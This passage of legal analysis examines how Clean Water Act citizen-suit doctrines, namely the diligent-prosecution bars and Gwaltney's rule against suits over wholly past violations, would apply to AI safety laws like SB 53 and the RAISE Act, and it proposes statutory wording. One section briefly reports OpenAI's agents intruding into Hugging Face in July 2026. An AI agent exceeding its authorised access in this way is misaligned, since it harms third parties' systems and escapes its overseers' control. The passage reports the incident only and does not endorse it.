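If the government brings its own case during the waiting period, the diligent-prosecution bar normally stops the citizen from suing. Under the Clean Water Act's main version of this bar, section 505(b)(1)(B), no citizen may start a suit if EPA or a state "has commenced and is diligently prosecuting" a civil or criminal case in court "to require compliance with the standard, limitation, or order" at issue. If an AI law copied this text, a letter like the one fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI in August 2026 would not block a citizen suit, because a letter is not a court case.

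### What the government must have done

A government case blocks a citizen suit only if the government filed it in court before the citizen sued. In *Conn. Fund for Environment v. L & W Industries*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in 1986, a citizen group had sued on December 21, 1983, when neither EPA nor the state had a case in progress. The company argued that Connecticut had been enforcing a consent judgment, a settlement approved by a judge, through its environmental agency. The judge held that work at the agency level did not count.

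The Toxic Substances Control Act has a narrower bar on citizen suits. The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2023) explains that only a civil action by the US Attorney General in federal court blocks a citizen's suit under the Act, because states cannot take over its enforcement.

The government's case must also seek compliance with the same standard, limitation or order as the citizen's. The Clean Air Act has almost identical wording, which the Tenth Circuit (2026) applied on August 3 in a suit by environmental groups against Suncor Energy. The trial judge had dismissed the suit under the bar, but the appeals court found that his analysis had "departed from the text enacted by Congress". The MGKF Litigation Blog, written by lawyers, called the decision a partial victory for the groups.

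A citizen whose suit is blocked may still join the government's case, but the Clean Water Act guarantees that right only in federal court. Attorneys general would normally enforce SB 53 and the RAISE Act in state court, so a legislature that copied the Clean Water Act's guarantee word for word would rarely give citizens a right to join.

### How closely courts look at diligence

Courts presume that the government is diligent, and the citizen has to prove otherwise. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, Judge Anderson (1995) called this burden heavy. A citizen does not meet it just by showing that she would have sought a tougher settlement. He quoted a Seventh Circuit opinion for the practical reason: "An Administrator unable to make concessions is unable to obtain them." A company has little reason to settle with EPA if a private plaintiff can reopen the deal.

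Some citizens have overcome the presumption. A New York judge found that a state agency had behaved "as a pen pal, not a prosecutor" when it let a polluter put off compliance. In an Indiana case, the state accepted $10,000 to settle hundreds of violations that each carried a maximum penalty of $25,000. The company's lawyer had walked the settlement through the agency's offices in one day, although approval usually took four to six weeks.

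Because Congress used the present tense ("is diligently prosecuting"), citizens have argued that the bar ends when the government's case does. Anderson rejected that reading, under which a citizen could wait for the government to finish and then sue over the same violations, however well the government had handled them.

When a consent decree stays in force for years, its enforcement matters as well as its terms. In 2012, the Fifth Circuit sent a case against Baton Rouge back to the trial court to decide whether an existing consent decree and the government's efforts to enforce it amounted to diligent prosecution. The court also held that the diligent-prosecution bar does not limit a judge's jurisdiction. Crowell & Moring's *Citizen Suit Watch* (2012) predicted that the jurisdictional holding would make it harder for defendants to have a case dismissed at the start.

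### The lawsuit that Laidlaw arranged against itself

Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and discharged its treated wastewater into the North Tyger River. From January 1988, its permit limited mercury to 1.3 parts per billion. The company tried several treatment systems but kept exceeding the limit. On April 10, 1992, Friends of the Earth and a local group notified Laidlaw, EPA and the state's Department of Health and Environmental Control that they intended to sue.

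The department usually settled such cases through an administrative procedure. Laidlaw's lawyer asked it to go to court instead, because a court case would block the citizens' suit. The department's head of water pollution replied that he had no interest in doing so, but would agree if Laidlaw supplied the extra resources. The department had filed only two such court cases before, both at the defendant's request, and its policy was against filing one to block a citizen suit.

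Department officials met Laidlaw on Friday, June 5, and the two sides had a deal by Monday, though the department normally took 30 to 45 days to reach one. On June 9, the sixtieth day after the citizens' letter, a junior lawyer at Laidlaw's law firm collected the department's signatures on a complaint against his own client and a consent order settling it. He had written the first drafts of both. He filed the complaint in Spartanburg and paid the department's filing fee. A state judge approved the settlement the next day. The citizens sued on June 12.

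Laidlaw agreed to pay $100,000 and to make "every effort" to meet the mercury limit, which is less than a duty to meet it. The order set no penalties for future violations, and it released Laidlaw from liability for violations while it was in effect, which would be until the company complied. The department had counted 227 violations. Its guidance recommended a penalty of $1,000 for each, or $227,000 in total, and the legal maximum was $2.27 million. The enforcement officer testified that he had worked out his opening figure of $120,000 in his head.

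Anderson heard seven days of testimony and asked for the views of the US Justice Department, which generally supported the citizens. He held that South Carolina had not prosecuted diligently. He found the haste and Laidlaw's role in the filing "somewhat suspect", but not decisive on their own. He gave more weight to the fact that the citizens had no chance to join a case that was over in a day, so he examined the settlement more closely and counted its lenient terms against the state.

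The penalty was the strongest evidence. The department had never calculated what Laidlaw gained by buying its treatment equipment years late. A company that postpones a purchase can invest the money in the meantime, and Anderson accepted an expert's estimate that Laidlaw could have earned 15.25 percent a year. At that rate, delaying a $1 million purchase by one year is worth about $150,000 before tax. Anderson did not calculate Laidlaw's total gain, but he found that it was well above the $100,000 penalty, so the company was better off than if it had complied on time.

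Business groups protested that states would now have to make this calculation in every case. Anderson answered that he had ruled on "the peculiar facts" and that a failure to recover the polluter's gain would not always show a lack of diligence. The decision is therefore a narrower precedent than it first appears. A company that drafted the complaint against itself but agreed to a larger penalty, a firm duty to comply and a few weeks of public comment might well have blocked the citizens' suit. The citizens also had to wait almost three years for the ruling, since Laidlaw moved to dismiss in July 1992 and Anderson did not reject its argument until April 1995. The case later reached the Supreme Court on the separate question of standing.

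### Penalties that an agency imposes itself

In 1987, Congress let EPA impose Clean Water Act penalties without going to court, and it wrote a separate bar to match. Under section 309(g)(6), a citizen may not bring a "civil penalty action" over a violation in any of these situations:

- EPA has started, and is diligently pursuing, its own administrative penalty case
- a state is doing the same under a "comparable" state law
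- EPA or the state has issued a final order, and the violator has paid the penalty

The bar does not apply if the citizen sued before the agency started its case, or if she sent her notice before the agency started and sued within 120 days of sending it. The citizens had sent their notice before the department opened its proceeding, so Laidlaw had good reason to want a court case.

Courts disagree about whether an agency penalty also blocks a citizen suit that seeks only an order to comply. In 2013, Massachusetts accused the developer of a building site in Worcester of letting muddy water run into the Blackstone River. The developer settled, agreeing to pay $8,000, do some remedial work and accept set penalties for future discharges. Almost three years later, a river group sued over continuing erosion and asked for penalties and an injunction. A First Circuit precedent from 1991 blocked both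 requests.

The full First Circuit overruled that precedent in *Blackstone Headwaters Coalition, Inc. v. Gallo Builders, Inc.* (2022). Chief Judge Barron, writing for the court, reasoned that an injunction is not a "civil penalty". The drafting history supported this reading. The House had proposed blocking any citizen suit, but Congress adopted the Senate's narrower phrase, and the Senate committee had explained that suits for injunctions could continue. The river group could therefore still pursue an injunction, though it lost its claim for penalties.

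The Tenth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2005. Under its reading, a court case by the state blocks the whole citizen suit, while an agency case blocks only penalties. The Eighth Circuit held in 1994 that an agency case blocks injunctions too, because it thought any other result unreasonable. The First Circuit's reading is more persuasive. The Eighth Circuit relied on the policy of leaving enforcement mainly to the government, but Congress considered a bar that wide and chose different words.

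Courts also differ over when an agency has started an "action". Arabella Farm, in South Carolina, cleared 20 acres of steep land for an orchard, a vineyard and a wedding barn without a stormwater permit. In September 2019, the state sent the farm a notice of alleged violation and invited it to an informal conference, closed to the public. Two conservation groups sent their own notice in November and sued after 60 days. A month later, the farm agreed with the state to pay $6,000 and get a permit.

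The trial judge dismissed the groups' federal claims, and the Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Naturaland Trust v. Dakota Finance LLC*, Judge Heytens (2022) compared the state's notice to a demand letter sent before a lawsuit. On his reading, an agency starts an action when it begins a formal process that the public learns about. The Seventh Circuit had used a similar test. EPA's penalty case against SpaceX over its Texas launch site is an example of such a process. The docket, EPA's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, lists at least six public comments from September and October 2024, before the consent agreement of January 15, 2025.

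In dissent, Judge Quattlebaum noted that South Carolina had described the notice as "the first step in the administrative enforcement process". He read the Eighth Circuit's 1994 decision as requiring courts to respect a state's choice of procedure. But he would still have let the groups continue seeking an injunction. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 15, 2023, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Sustains High Bar to Diligent Prosecution Defense for Clean Water*.

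In *Fourth Circuit Holds Regulatory Notice of Violation Insufficient to Bar Private Party*, the law firm Schiff Hardin advised companies that receive a citizen's letter to make sure they have more than a notice of violation from the regulator before the waiting period ends, as Laidlaw's lawyers had done thirty years earlier.

### Which acts of AI officials should count

Suppose that California and New York copy both bars into their AI laws, with the state's own Attorney General and agencies in place of EPA and "a State". Six things that officials might do would have these results:

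| Official act | Would it stop a citizen suit? |
|---|---|
| Open an investigation | No |
| Send a letter with demands | No |
| Sign an agreement out of court | No |
| File a suit | Yes, if it enforces the same duty and the state pursues it |
| Obtain a consent judgment | Yes, unless the citizen proves a lack of diligence |
| Impose a penalty through New York's Department of Financial Services | No, for a suit over the six duties |

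**An investigation** should not block a citizen suit, because outsiders may not know that it exists. California's Attorney General, for example, would not say whether his office was investigating OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. If investigations blocked suits, a citizen could not tell whether she was free to sue, and an official could stop her by opening an investigation and never pursuing it.

A letter is at least visible, and the fifteen attorneys general asked more of OpenAI in theirs than South Carolina asked of Arabella Farm when the state proposed a meeting. But their letter did not open a case in which anyone could order OpenAI to comply or pay.

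**An agreement out of court** is harder to dismiss as a reason to block the suit. Within a few weeks, the Attorney General might persuade Northmoor, the invented developer, to run the skipped test and publish the missing summary. The public would gain, and Northmoor would be annoyed to face a citizen suit anyway. But the Attorney General can protect the deal by filing it with a complaint and asking a judge to approve it, which took South Carolina two days. The Sacramento group could then read the terms in the public record.

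**A filed suit** would block the group's suit, but the copied wording leaves room to argue otherwise. The government's case must be one "to require compliance", and SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a penalty. The group could argue that a demand for money over a test skipped before March 1 does not require Northmoor to comply with anything. A drafter should replace "to require compliance" with "to enforce".

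The government's suit must also concern the same duty as the group's. If the Attorney General sued only over the missing summary, the group could still sue over the skipped test. A consumer-protection suit over Northmoor's safety claims would not block the group's suit either, because it would not enforce SB 53. A sensible judge might still pause the group's case if both cases depended on the same evidence.

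**A consent judgment** raises the questions Anderson asked about Laidlaw, but the one about money would need a new answer. Northmoor's gain could mean the fee it saved by not hiring the specialists, which a $1 million penalty might easily exceed. It could also mean the income from releasing the model early. Northmoor takes in about $167 million in an average month, so if the early release brought in just 2 percent of that, or $3.3 million, the gain would exceed the $2 million California could seek for both breaches. A court could hardly find that the Attorney General lacked diligence for failing to recover more than the law allows. It would do better to ask how close the penalty came to the maximum and whether the judgment requires Northmoor to run the test before its next release.

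**A penalty from the Department of Financial Services** would fall under the administrative bar, because the department gives notice and a hearing but does not go to court. The bar covers only the violation the agency punished, and the department can fine only registration violations, so its fines would not block a suit over a missing test. If New York later let the department punish breaches of the six duties, the dispute in *Gallo Builders* would become important, and the legislature should settle it by stating in the statute whether a citizen may still seek an injunction.

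### A settlement in another state

A developer that breaks its framework will often violate more than one state's law. Northmoor's March release, for example, may violate both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If New York settles first, the company will object to facing a citizen suit in California over the same conduct.

If California copied the Clean Water Act's text into SB 53, a government case would block a citizen's suit only if it sought to require compliance with SB 53. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA, the states and citizens all enforce one federal scheme, so a state's case can stand in for a citizen's. But New York's Attorney General cannot enforce SB 53, and a judgment under New York's RAISE Act does not require compliance with California's law. An agreement signed by a group of states would block a suit in California only if California's Attorney General joined it and took it to court there.

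A suit under one state's law should go ahead even if the developer has settled with another state, but the judge should have to take account of any penalty the developer has already paid for the same conduct. California's and New York's laws are so alike that a developer could otherwise pay twice for one mistake. If any state's settlement protected a developer in every state, the developer would look for the most accommodating attorney general, and Laidlaw needed only one willing agency. New York's duties are also stricter in places, so a settlement under California's law might leave part of New York's unenforced.

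### The case for a wide bar, and for a narrow one

Supporters of a wide bar want one public authority to decide what the law requires. The law firm Mintz, in *You should care that the First Circuit decided yesterday to reconsider again*, argued that rules should apply to everyone in the same way and that professionals with the right expertise should administer them, rather than citizens and judges who aren't required to have technical knowledge. Washington Legal Foundation's *Supplement or Supplant* (2022) adds that Congress intended citizen suits only for cases where officials "cannot or will not command compliance". The point has some force for AI because nobody yet knows how much detail a framework needs, and a badly chosen citizen suit could produce the first ruling on that question.

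But an attorney general who wants control can take it by filing a case. The federal government asked for no more than this in *Gallo Builders*, where it supported the river group's narrow reading of the administrative bar. A wider bar would mainly help officials who want to block citizen suits without going to court.

A wide bar would also spare companies from defending two cases over the same violation, but judges can already limit that burden. Barron cites a Colorado judge who refused an injunction because the defendant was obeying the state's orders and the river was improving.

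The need for confidential negotiation is a stronger reason to block private suits in AI than in water pollution. To explain why it skipped a test, a developer may have to show officials how its model could help someone make a weapon, and it will be less open if a private plaintiff can demand the same papers a month later. A 60-day wait before private plaintiffs can sue leaves enough time for some of these talks. For longer ones, the Attorney General can file a short complaint that names the duty and the date but leaves out the technical details, then keep negotiating while the complaint blocks private suits. Under a narrow bar, talks that outlast the 60 days block a private suit only if the government has filed a case.

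The argument for a narrow bar is that governments sometimes settle for very little. The Worcester developer paid $8,000 and Arabella Farm paid $6,000. Texas regulators settled with SpaceX for $3,750 over discharges at its launch site and deferred part of that amount, according to the Texas Tribune's *South Texas groups sue TCEQ for temporarily allowing SpaceX to discharge industrial* (2024). A company can therefore sometimes block a citizen's penalty claim by paying a few thousand dollars. The small sums do not prove that officials were too friendly, since the violations may have been minor or the evidence weak.

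Supporters of a wide bar reply that the diligence test already screens out bad settlements. It screened out Laidlaw's, but only after seven days of testimony and nearly three years, by which time an AI developer would have replaced the model several times. A legislature could prevent most such disputes by making the bar conditional on publishing each proposed settlement and allowing at least 30 days for public comment. Federal regulations already give states that run water-permit programs the option of following this procedure. The Attorney General could still block the citizen suit by filing a complaint by the sixtieth day, and it would stay blocked while the public read the proposed terms.

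## Violations that ended before the suit

A developer that receives a notice letter can defend itself by complying before the waiting period ends, which is simpler than persuading the Attorney General to sue it. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that citizens generally cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over a wholly past violation. The case concerned a meatpacking plant that had stopped breaking its permit a month before the plaintiffs sued. The same rule could block more suits under an AI law than under the Clean Water Act, because several SB 53 duties fall due at a single moment, such as the release of a model, while a factory discharges every day.

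### The meatpacker on the Pagan River

Gwaltney took over a pork plant in Smithfield, Virginia, in October 1981, along with a permit that limited seven pollutants in its wastewater. Over the next three years it exceeded its nitrogen limit 87 times, its chlorine limit 34 times and its fecal coliform limit 31 times, and recorded them in its own monitoring reports. The company installed new chlorination equipment in March 1982, and the last chlorine violation came that October. It upgraded the main treatment system in October 1983 but still exceeded its nitrogen limit during the winter. The last nitrogen violation was on May 15, 1984.

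Two conservation groups, the Chesapeake Bay Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sent their notice in February and sued on June 15, alleging that Gwaltney "has violated" its permit and "will continue to violate" it.

After finding the company liable, Judge Merhige counted each breach of a monthly average as a breach on every day of that month. That came to 653 days, and 13 breaches of daily limits brought the total to 666. At $10,000 a day, the maximum penalty was $6.66 million. He imposed $1,285,322 after considering the company's gain from delay and the seriousness of the violations, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd.* (1986). Chlorine accounted for $995,500 of the penalty and nitrogen for $289,822.

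In May 1985, after the trial, Gwaltney argued for the first time that the groups had sued too late. It relied on a Fifth Circuit decision from the same year. That case concerned an oil pipeline that had broken once, and the court required a violation on the day of filing. In 1986 the Fourth Circuit ruled against Gwaltney and allowed suits over wholly past violations, citing a New Jersey judge's view that "the taint of a past violation is continuing". The First Circuit then took a middle position and allowed a suit if the defendant was likely to violate again.

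### The Court's reasons, and the objections

All eight justices who took part agreed that citizens cannot sue over wholly past violations. Justice Marshall's opinion relied first on the wording of the statute, which lets a citizen sue a person "alleged to be in violation". He admitted that the phrase was ambiguous, but he thought it most naturally meant a continuous or intermittent violation. He noted that Congress could have written "to have violated" instead. Congress had also used the same phrase in the Clean Air Act and other statutes under which citizens could then get only a court order governing future conduct.

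Miller (1988), in *Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd. v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc.*, thought this gave Congress too much credit. He argued that the drafters of the Clean Water Act copied the Clean Air Act's provision almost word for word and added penalties, which concern past conduct, without reconsidering the verb's tense. The plaintiffs also pointed out that EPA's own enforcement section refers to a person who "is in violation", yet hardly anyone doubted that EPA could seek penalties for past violations. Marshall replied that EPA gets its penalty power from a separate subsection that lacks those words, whereas the citizens' section puts penalties and court orders in the same sentence. Miller is probably right about how the provision was drafted, but Marshall's reading fits the text that Congress passed.

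Marshall also inferred from the notice rule that the violator gets notice so that it can comply fully and make the suit unnecessary. If citizens could sue over past violations, complying would not prevent the suit, and notice to the violator would be "gratuitous". Miller answered that many plants cannot comply within 60 days because they have to build something first. He added that a company can use the time to show the citizens that no violation occurred, or to settle. Notice would therefore still be useful if citizens could sue over past violations, which weakens Marshall's argument but does not refute it.

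The Court also wanted citizens to supplement the government's enforcement, not replace it. Marshall imagined EPA waiving a polluter's penalties in return for the polluter installing expensive machinery that the law does not require. Citizens would undo that bargain if they could sue for the penalties years later. This is the Court's weakest argument. Miller rightly objected that EPA could block the citizen suit by putting the bargain into a consent decree, and that the same conflict arises when a violation is still going on.

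Both sides cited Senator Muskie, one of the Act's main authors, who had told the Senate that citizens could sue a person "alleged to be, or to have been, in violation". He then mentioned continuous, occasional and sporadic violations, and Marshall concluded that Muskie had in mind a polluter that breaks its permit one month in three. Miller accepted that the plaintiffs had quoted the senator out of context, but objected that the Court had ignored the purpose of penalties. Earlier in 1987, the Court had held that Congress meant Clean Water Act penalties to deter, punish and provide restitution, all of which respond to what a violator has already done. A company that can escape penalties by complying at the last moment has less reason to comply early.

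Miller's point about deterrence could not change the words the Court had to interpret, but a legislature writing a new AI law can take it into account when choosing the verb.

*Gwaltney* limits only citizen suits. Gwaltney's parent company, Smithfield Foods, later argued that the decision also barred a suit by the federal government. The appeals court upheld the company's liability, according to OpenJurist's *United States of America v. Smithfield Foods Incorporated*.

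### What a plaintiff must allege and prove

The ruling did not end the case, because a violation that has stopped may start again. The Court held that a citizen may sue if she alleges in good faith that the violation is continuous or intermittent, with a reasonable likelihood that the polluter will violate again. She must make a reasonable inquiry before filing, but she does not have to prove the allegation until trial. The defendant can challenge it with evidence before then. A defendant that complies after she sues can ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, but it must show that it is "absolutely clear" the violation could not reasonably be expected to recur.

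Justice Scalia, writing for himself and two colleagues, would have required proof whenever the defendant disputed the allegation. But he read "in violation" broadly, as describing "a state, rather than an act". He wrote, "A good or lucky day is not a state of compliance." On his view, a company remains in violation until it has clearly removed the cause.

That idea would be useful against an AI developer whose breach came from how it organizes its work. Northmoor, the invented developer, could post its missing risk summary in an afternoon and still have a process that lets it release models before anyone has written their risk summaries.

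### Nitrogen and chlorine

In April 1988, the Fourth Circuit held that the groups' allegation was adequate and sent the case back to Merhige to decide whether they had proved it, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chesapeake Bay Found. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1988). The groups could prove it by showing a violation on or after the day they sued, or by showing that intermittent violations were likely to recur. The court said that intermittent violations remain ongoing until "there is no real likelihood of repetition".

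Merhige (1988), in *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd*, found that the groups had succeeded. By then everyone agreed that the new treatment system had worked. But at the December 1984 trial, the groups' expert had expected the plant to break its nitrogen limit again that winter, and one of Gwaltney's own witnesses had admitted to "some doubt every year". Merhige reinstated the whole penalty. Gwaltney argued that the chlorine violations, at least, were over, but Merhige thought the appeals court's instructions did not allow him to consider that.

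In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1989), the Fourth Circuit agreed on appeal with Merhige about nitrogen. The risk of further violations had to be assessed as it stood on the day of the suit, so the company's near-perfect record afterward did not help it. Complying after the suit also did not free the company from penalties for earlier violations of the same limit, although Miller had predicted that it probably would.

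However, the groups lost the chlorine penalty, which was 77 percent of the total, because the last chlorine violation had occurred 20 months before they sued. They had to show an ongoing violation of each limit, not just of the permit as a whole, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chesapeake Bay Found. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1989).

A court could treat an AI developer's framework the same way. If a developer had broken ten promises in its framework and was still breaking one, a citizen could seek penalties only for that one, unless she could show that others were likely to recur.

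### How three statutes word it

Congress has used at least three formulas for the timing of a violation. The hazardous-waste law, RCRA, contains two of them.

| Provision | Whom a citizen may sue | Does it reach conduct that has ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, section 505 | A person "alleged to be in violation" | Only if the violation is likely to recur |
| Clean Air Act, section 304, since 1990 | A person alleged "to have violated", if there is evidence of repetition, or "to be in violation" | Yes, if the violation was repeated |
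| RCRA, clause on permits and standards | A person "alleged to be in violation" | Only if the violation is likely to recur |
| RCRA, clause on dangerous waste, since 1984 | A person "who has contributed or who is contributing" to handling waste that may endanger health or the environment | Yes, if the waste is still a danger |

In 1990, three years after *Gwaltney*, Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act but left the Clean Water Act unchanged. Under the new wording, Gwaltney would probably have had to pay for its chlorine violations too, since it had broken that limit 34 times. A company that broke a limit once and never again would still be safe from a citizen suit.

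RCRA's 1984 clause lets citizens sue even if the conduct ended decades ago, but the danger has to exist when they sue. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to let a restaurant company use the clause to recover the cost of a cleanup it had already finished. Miller's description of the clause as authorizing suits over wholly past violations is therefore slightly too broad.

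An AI version of this clause would cover a developer that had published a dangerous model's weights, because the copies and the danger would remain. But the plaintiff would have to prove that the model was dangerous, which is much harder than proving that a document is missing.

### Duties that fall due once

None of these formulas settles when a violation ends if the law requires one act before another. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires an owner to get a permit before building or substantially modifying a large source of air pollution, and the permit normally requires modern pollution controls. If the owner builds without a permit, the violation might end when construction ends, or it might continue for as long as the plant runs.

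In 2007, two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions in suits by the National Parks Conservation Association against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility. The suits concerned old modifications to a coal plant in Tennessee and another in Alabama. The utility argued that the deadline for suing had passed, which depended on whether the violations had continued. The Sixth Circuit held that the Tennessee violation had continued because the state's rules still let an owner get the construction permit after the work was done, so the duty to get it remained. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Alabama violation had ended with the construction work.

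Courts agreed with the Eleventh Circuit in several later decisions. In *Sierra Club v. Otter Tail Power* (2010), the Eighth Circuit treated the permit as a condition of building the plant, not of running it. In *United States v. Midwest Generation* (2013), Judge Easterbrook wrote for the Seventh Circuit that the violation is complete as soon as construction begins without a permit.

Courts in water cases have disagreed about whether pollution left in place is a continuing violation. In *Sasser v. EPA* (1993), the Fourth Circuit held that a landowner who fills a wetland without a permit commits a further violation each day the fill remains. The same year, the Second Circuit held that lead shot left on the bottom of Long Island Sound by a closed gun club was not a continuing violation. Otherwise, the requirement of a present violation would have excluded few suits over past pollution, since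 most pollution leaves something behind.

Developers and citizens could have the same dispute over SB 53. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model. A developer that released a model without one could argue, as the utility did, that its violation ended on the day of release.

### The six SB 53 duties

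The Attorney General does not have this problem. The penalty clause, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers a developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its framework, and it does not require the failure to continue. Suppose, though, that California added a citizen-suit section with the Clean Water Act's phrase "alleged to be in violation". California judges would not have to follow *Gwaltney*, which interprets a federal statute, but they would probably give the borrowed words the same meaning. No court has yet classified the six duties. The most likely results are these:

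1. **Publish and update a framework: continuing.** A developer without a framework is in violation every day until it posts one. The same is true of a missed yearly review, or of a revised framework that the developer has not published within 30 days. Posting the document during the waiting period ends the violation and prevents the suit, unless the developer has a record of missing these deadlines.
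2. **Follow the framework: depends on the promise.** If the developer has promised to keep model weights behind certain safeguards, it is in violation until it restores them, and restoring them during the wait prevents the suit. If it has promised to test every new model before release, each untested release is a separate breach. Testing afterward does not keep the promise, but it may help persuade a judge that the developer will test next time. If the promise concerns one named model, the developer can break it only once.
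3. **Publish a transparency report: probably continuing.** The developer would cite the power-plant cases. But it can still publish the report after the release, and customers can still use it, much as a Tennessee plant owner could still get a permit. Publishing during the wait ends the violation. The next release brings a new duty, so this breach is repeatable too.
4. **Send internal-use summaries to the state: continuing and repeatable.** Each summary remains overdue until the developer sends it, and on the ordinary schedule another falls due after three months. A 60-day wait would include one of those deadlines about two times in three. A developer that sent the overdue summary but missed the next deadline would have supplied evidence of an intermittent violation, though only the state could see it.
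5. **Report critical safety incidents: continuing until the developer reports.** The state still needs a report that has missed the 15-day deadline, and it accepts reports through the confidential channel that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. The 24-hour alert about an imminent risk of death or injury is different. Once the danger has passed, a late alert protects nobody, so this breach is best treated as complete when the 24 hours run out.
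6. **Make no false statements: complete at once.** The developer breaks this duty by making the statement. It can break it again by repeating the statement in a new document. Withdrawing the statement during the wait would leave the citizen nothing to sue over unless she could show that the developer was likely to repeat it.

Most of these breaches end if the developer complies after receiving the letter. This may be a good result when the missing item is a document, because the public or the state gets it within weeks and nobody pays for a lawsuit. But it also means the developer has nothing to fear from citizens until one of them notices the breach.

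### Four harder cases

Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident on June 1 and misses the June 16 deadline to report it. A citizen learns of the failure from an employee and sends a notice on July 1, and the developer files its report on July 20. The violation is over before the 60-day notice period ends on August 30. In *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, Justice Ginsburg (1998) read EPCRA as not permitting citizen suits over wholly past violations, and a court would probably see this late report as one. The citizen could still argue that the developer will be late again. But late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature, so a developer may never have a second incident to report.

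A false statement that the developer later deletes is even harder for a citizen to sue over. Suppose a developer writes on its website that outside experts have tested a model, when they have not. While the page is up, a citizen can argue that the developer makes the statement to each new reader. The developer would answer that it made the statement only once, when it posted the page, and could cite California's libel law, which generally treats a web page as published only once. After the developer deletes the page, the citizen loses on either theory, even though people who read it still believe what it said. A drafter could address this by providing that a false statement remains a violation until the developer publishes a correction as prominently as the original.

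The Sacramento group could argue that Northmoor remains in violation for as long as it sells the model it released without the specialists' test. Northmoor has the stronger argument under the power-plant decisions, because it promised a test before release and the model has already been released.

The group would do better to show that Northmoor is likely to skip the test again. One missed test is weak evidence compared with Gwaltney's 87 nitrogen violations, but the reason Northmoor missed it may help. The engineer could testify that managers moved the release date up and that nobody at the company can delay a release for a test. A judge following Scalia could find that Northmoor had not removed the cause of the violation. If Northmoor ran the test in April and adopted a rule against releasing any model without the specialists' signed report, the group would probably lose, and the next model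 would be safer.

Withdrawing the model might also end the case. Miller describes a First Circuit decision about Ciba-Geigy, which had violated its discharge permit for some time. Before the suit, the company ended its discharge by connecting its pipe to a city treatment plant, and the court upheld judgment for the company. If Northmoor withdrew its model on May 20, it could argue that nobody needs a risk summary for a model nobody can use. Customers would have used the model for 80 days by then, and its successor might share its weaknesses, but neither fact would make the violation a present one. A developer that had published the model's weights could not withdraw them, so its position would be closer to that of the landowner who leaves fill in a wetland.

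### How soon an AI incident is over

Gwaltney broke its nitrogen limit on and off for two and a half years, but the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted about three days, from July 11 to 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the intrusion on July 21. If it had violated a law with a 60-day notice rule, a citizen who sent her notice letter that day could not have sued until September 19, 68 days after the intrusion ended.

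California's Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on November 16. CBS News reports that the claims are public nuisance and unfair competition (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), so the case does not depend on SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Four months is not slow for a complex case, but a citizen suing under the *Gwaltney* rule after a similar delay would have to show that the event was likely to happen again.

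### Three wordings for an AI law

The Clean Water Act's phrase would need an addition to settle the argument about one-time duties. A legislature could write:

> Any person may sue a large frontier developer that is in violation of this chapter. If the developer fails to do something that this chapter or its framework requires before deployment, the violation continues until the developer does it or withdraws the model.

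This wording covers every missing document and, while the model is on sale, every skipped pre-release test. The Sacramento group could sue Northmoor in June if the specialists had still not run their test. The wording does not cover a late incident report that the developer has since filed, a false statement it has deleted or a model it has withdrawn. The developer therefore has a strong reason to comply during the waiting period but little reason to comply sooner.

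The 1990 Clean Air Act suggests an alternative:

> Any person may sue a large frontier developer that is in violation of this chapter, or that has violated the same duty more than once in the past three years, whether or not the violations concerned the same model.

This would allow suits over finished violations, but only from the second one on. Northmoor could skip one test without facing a citizen suit over it, and if a developer releases two or three frontier models a year, months might pass before it skipped a second test and someone could sue. The law would also need to define "the same duty." If the duty is to follow the framework, a skipped biological test in March and a lapse in weight security in September are two violations of it. If each promise in the framework is a separate duty, as each pollutant was in *Gwaltney*, neither is a repeat violation. The broader definition is better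 for an AI law, because a developer will have only a few occasions to break many of the promises in its framework.

The widest wording is also the shortest:

> Any person may sue a large frontier developer that has violated this chapter within the two years before the plaintiff's notice.

A citizen could then sue over all four hard cases and over Northmoor's missing summary, even if Northmoor had posted it the day after the letter arrived. The developer could no longer escape penalties by waiting to comply until someone noticed, which answers Miller's objection about deterrence. But it would have less incentive to fix the violation quickly, and, as Marshall feared, an informal deal with the Attorney General would not protect it. The legislature could restore some of that incentive by telling judges to reduce the penalty for a developer that complied during the waiting period.

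A single law can use more than one of these wordings, just as Congress decided separately for each EPCRA duty who could enforce it. The present-violation wording is enough for the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summaries, because the main aim there is to get the documents. Broken promises about testing, late incident reports and false statements need the wording that covers past violations, because a developer can rarely undo the harm by complying later. Northmoor could then avoid a suit over the missing summary by posting it, but it could still be sued over the test.

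## Penalties paid to the treasury

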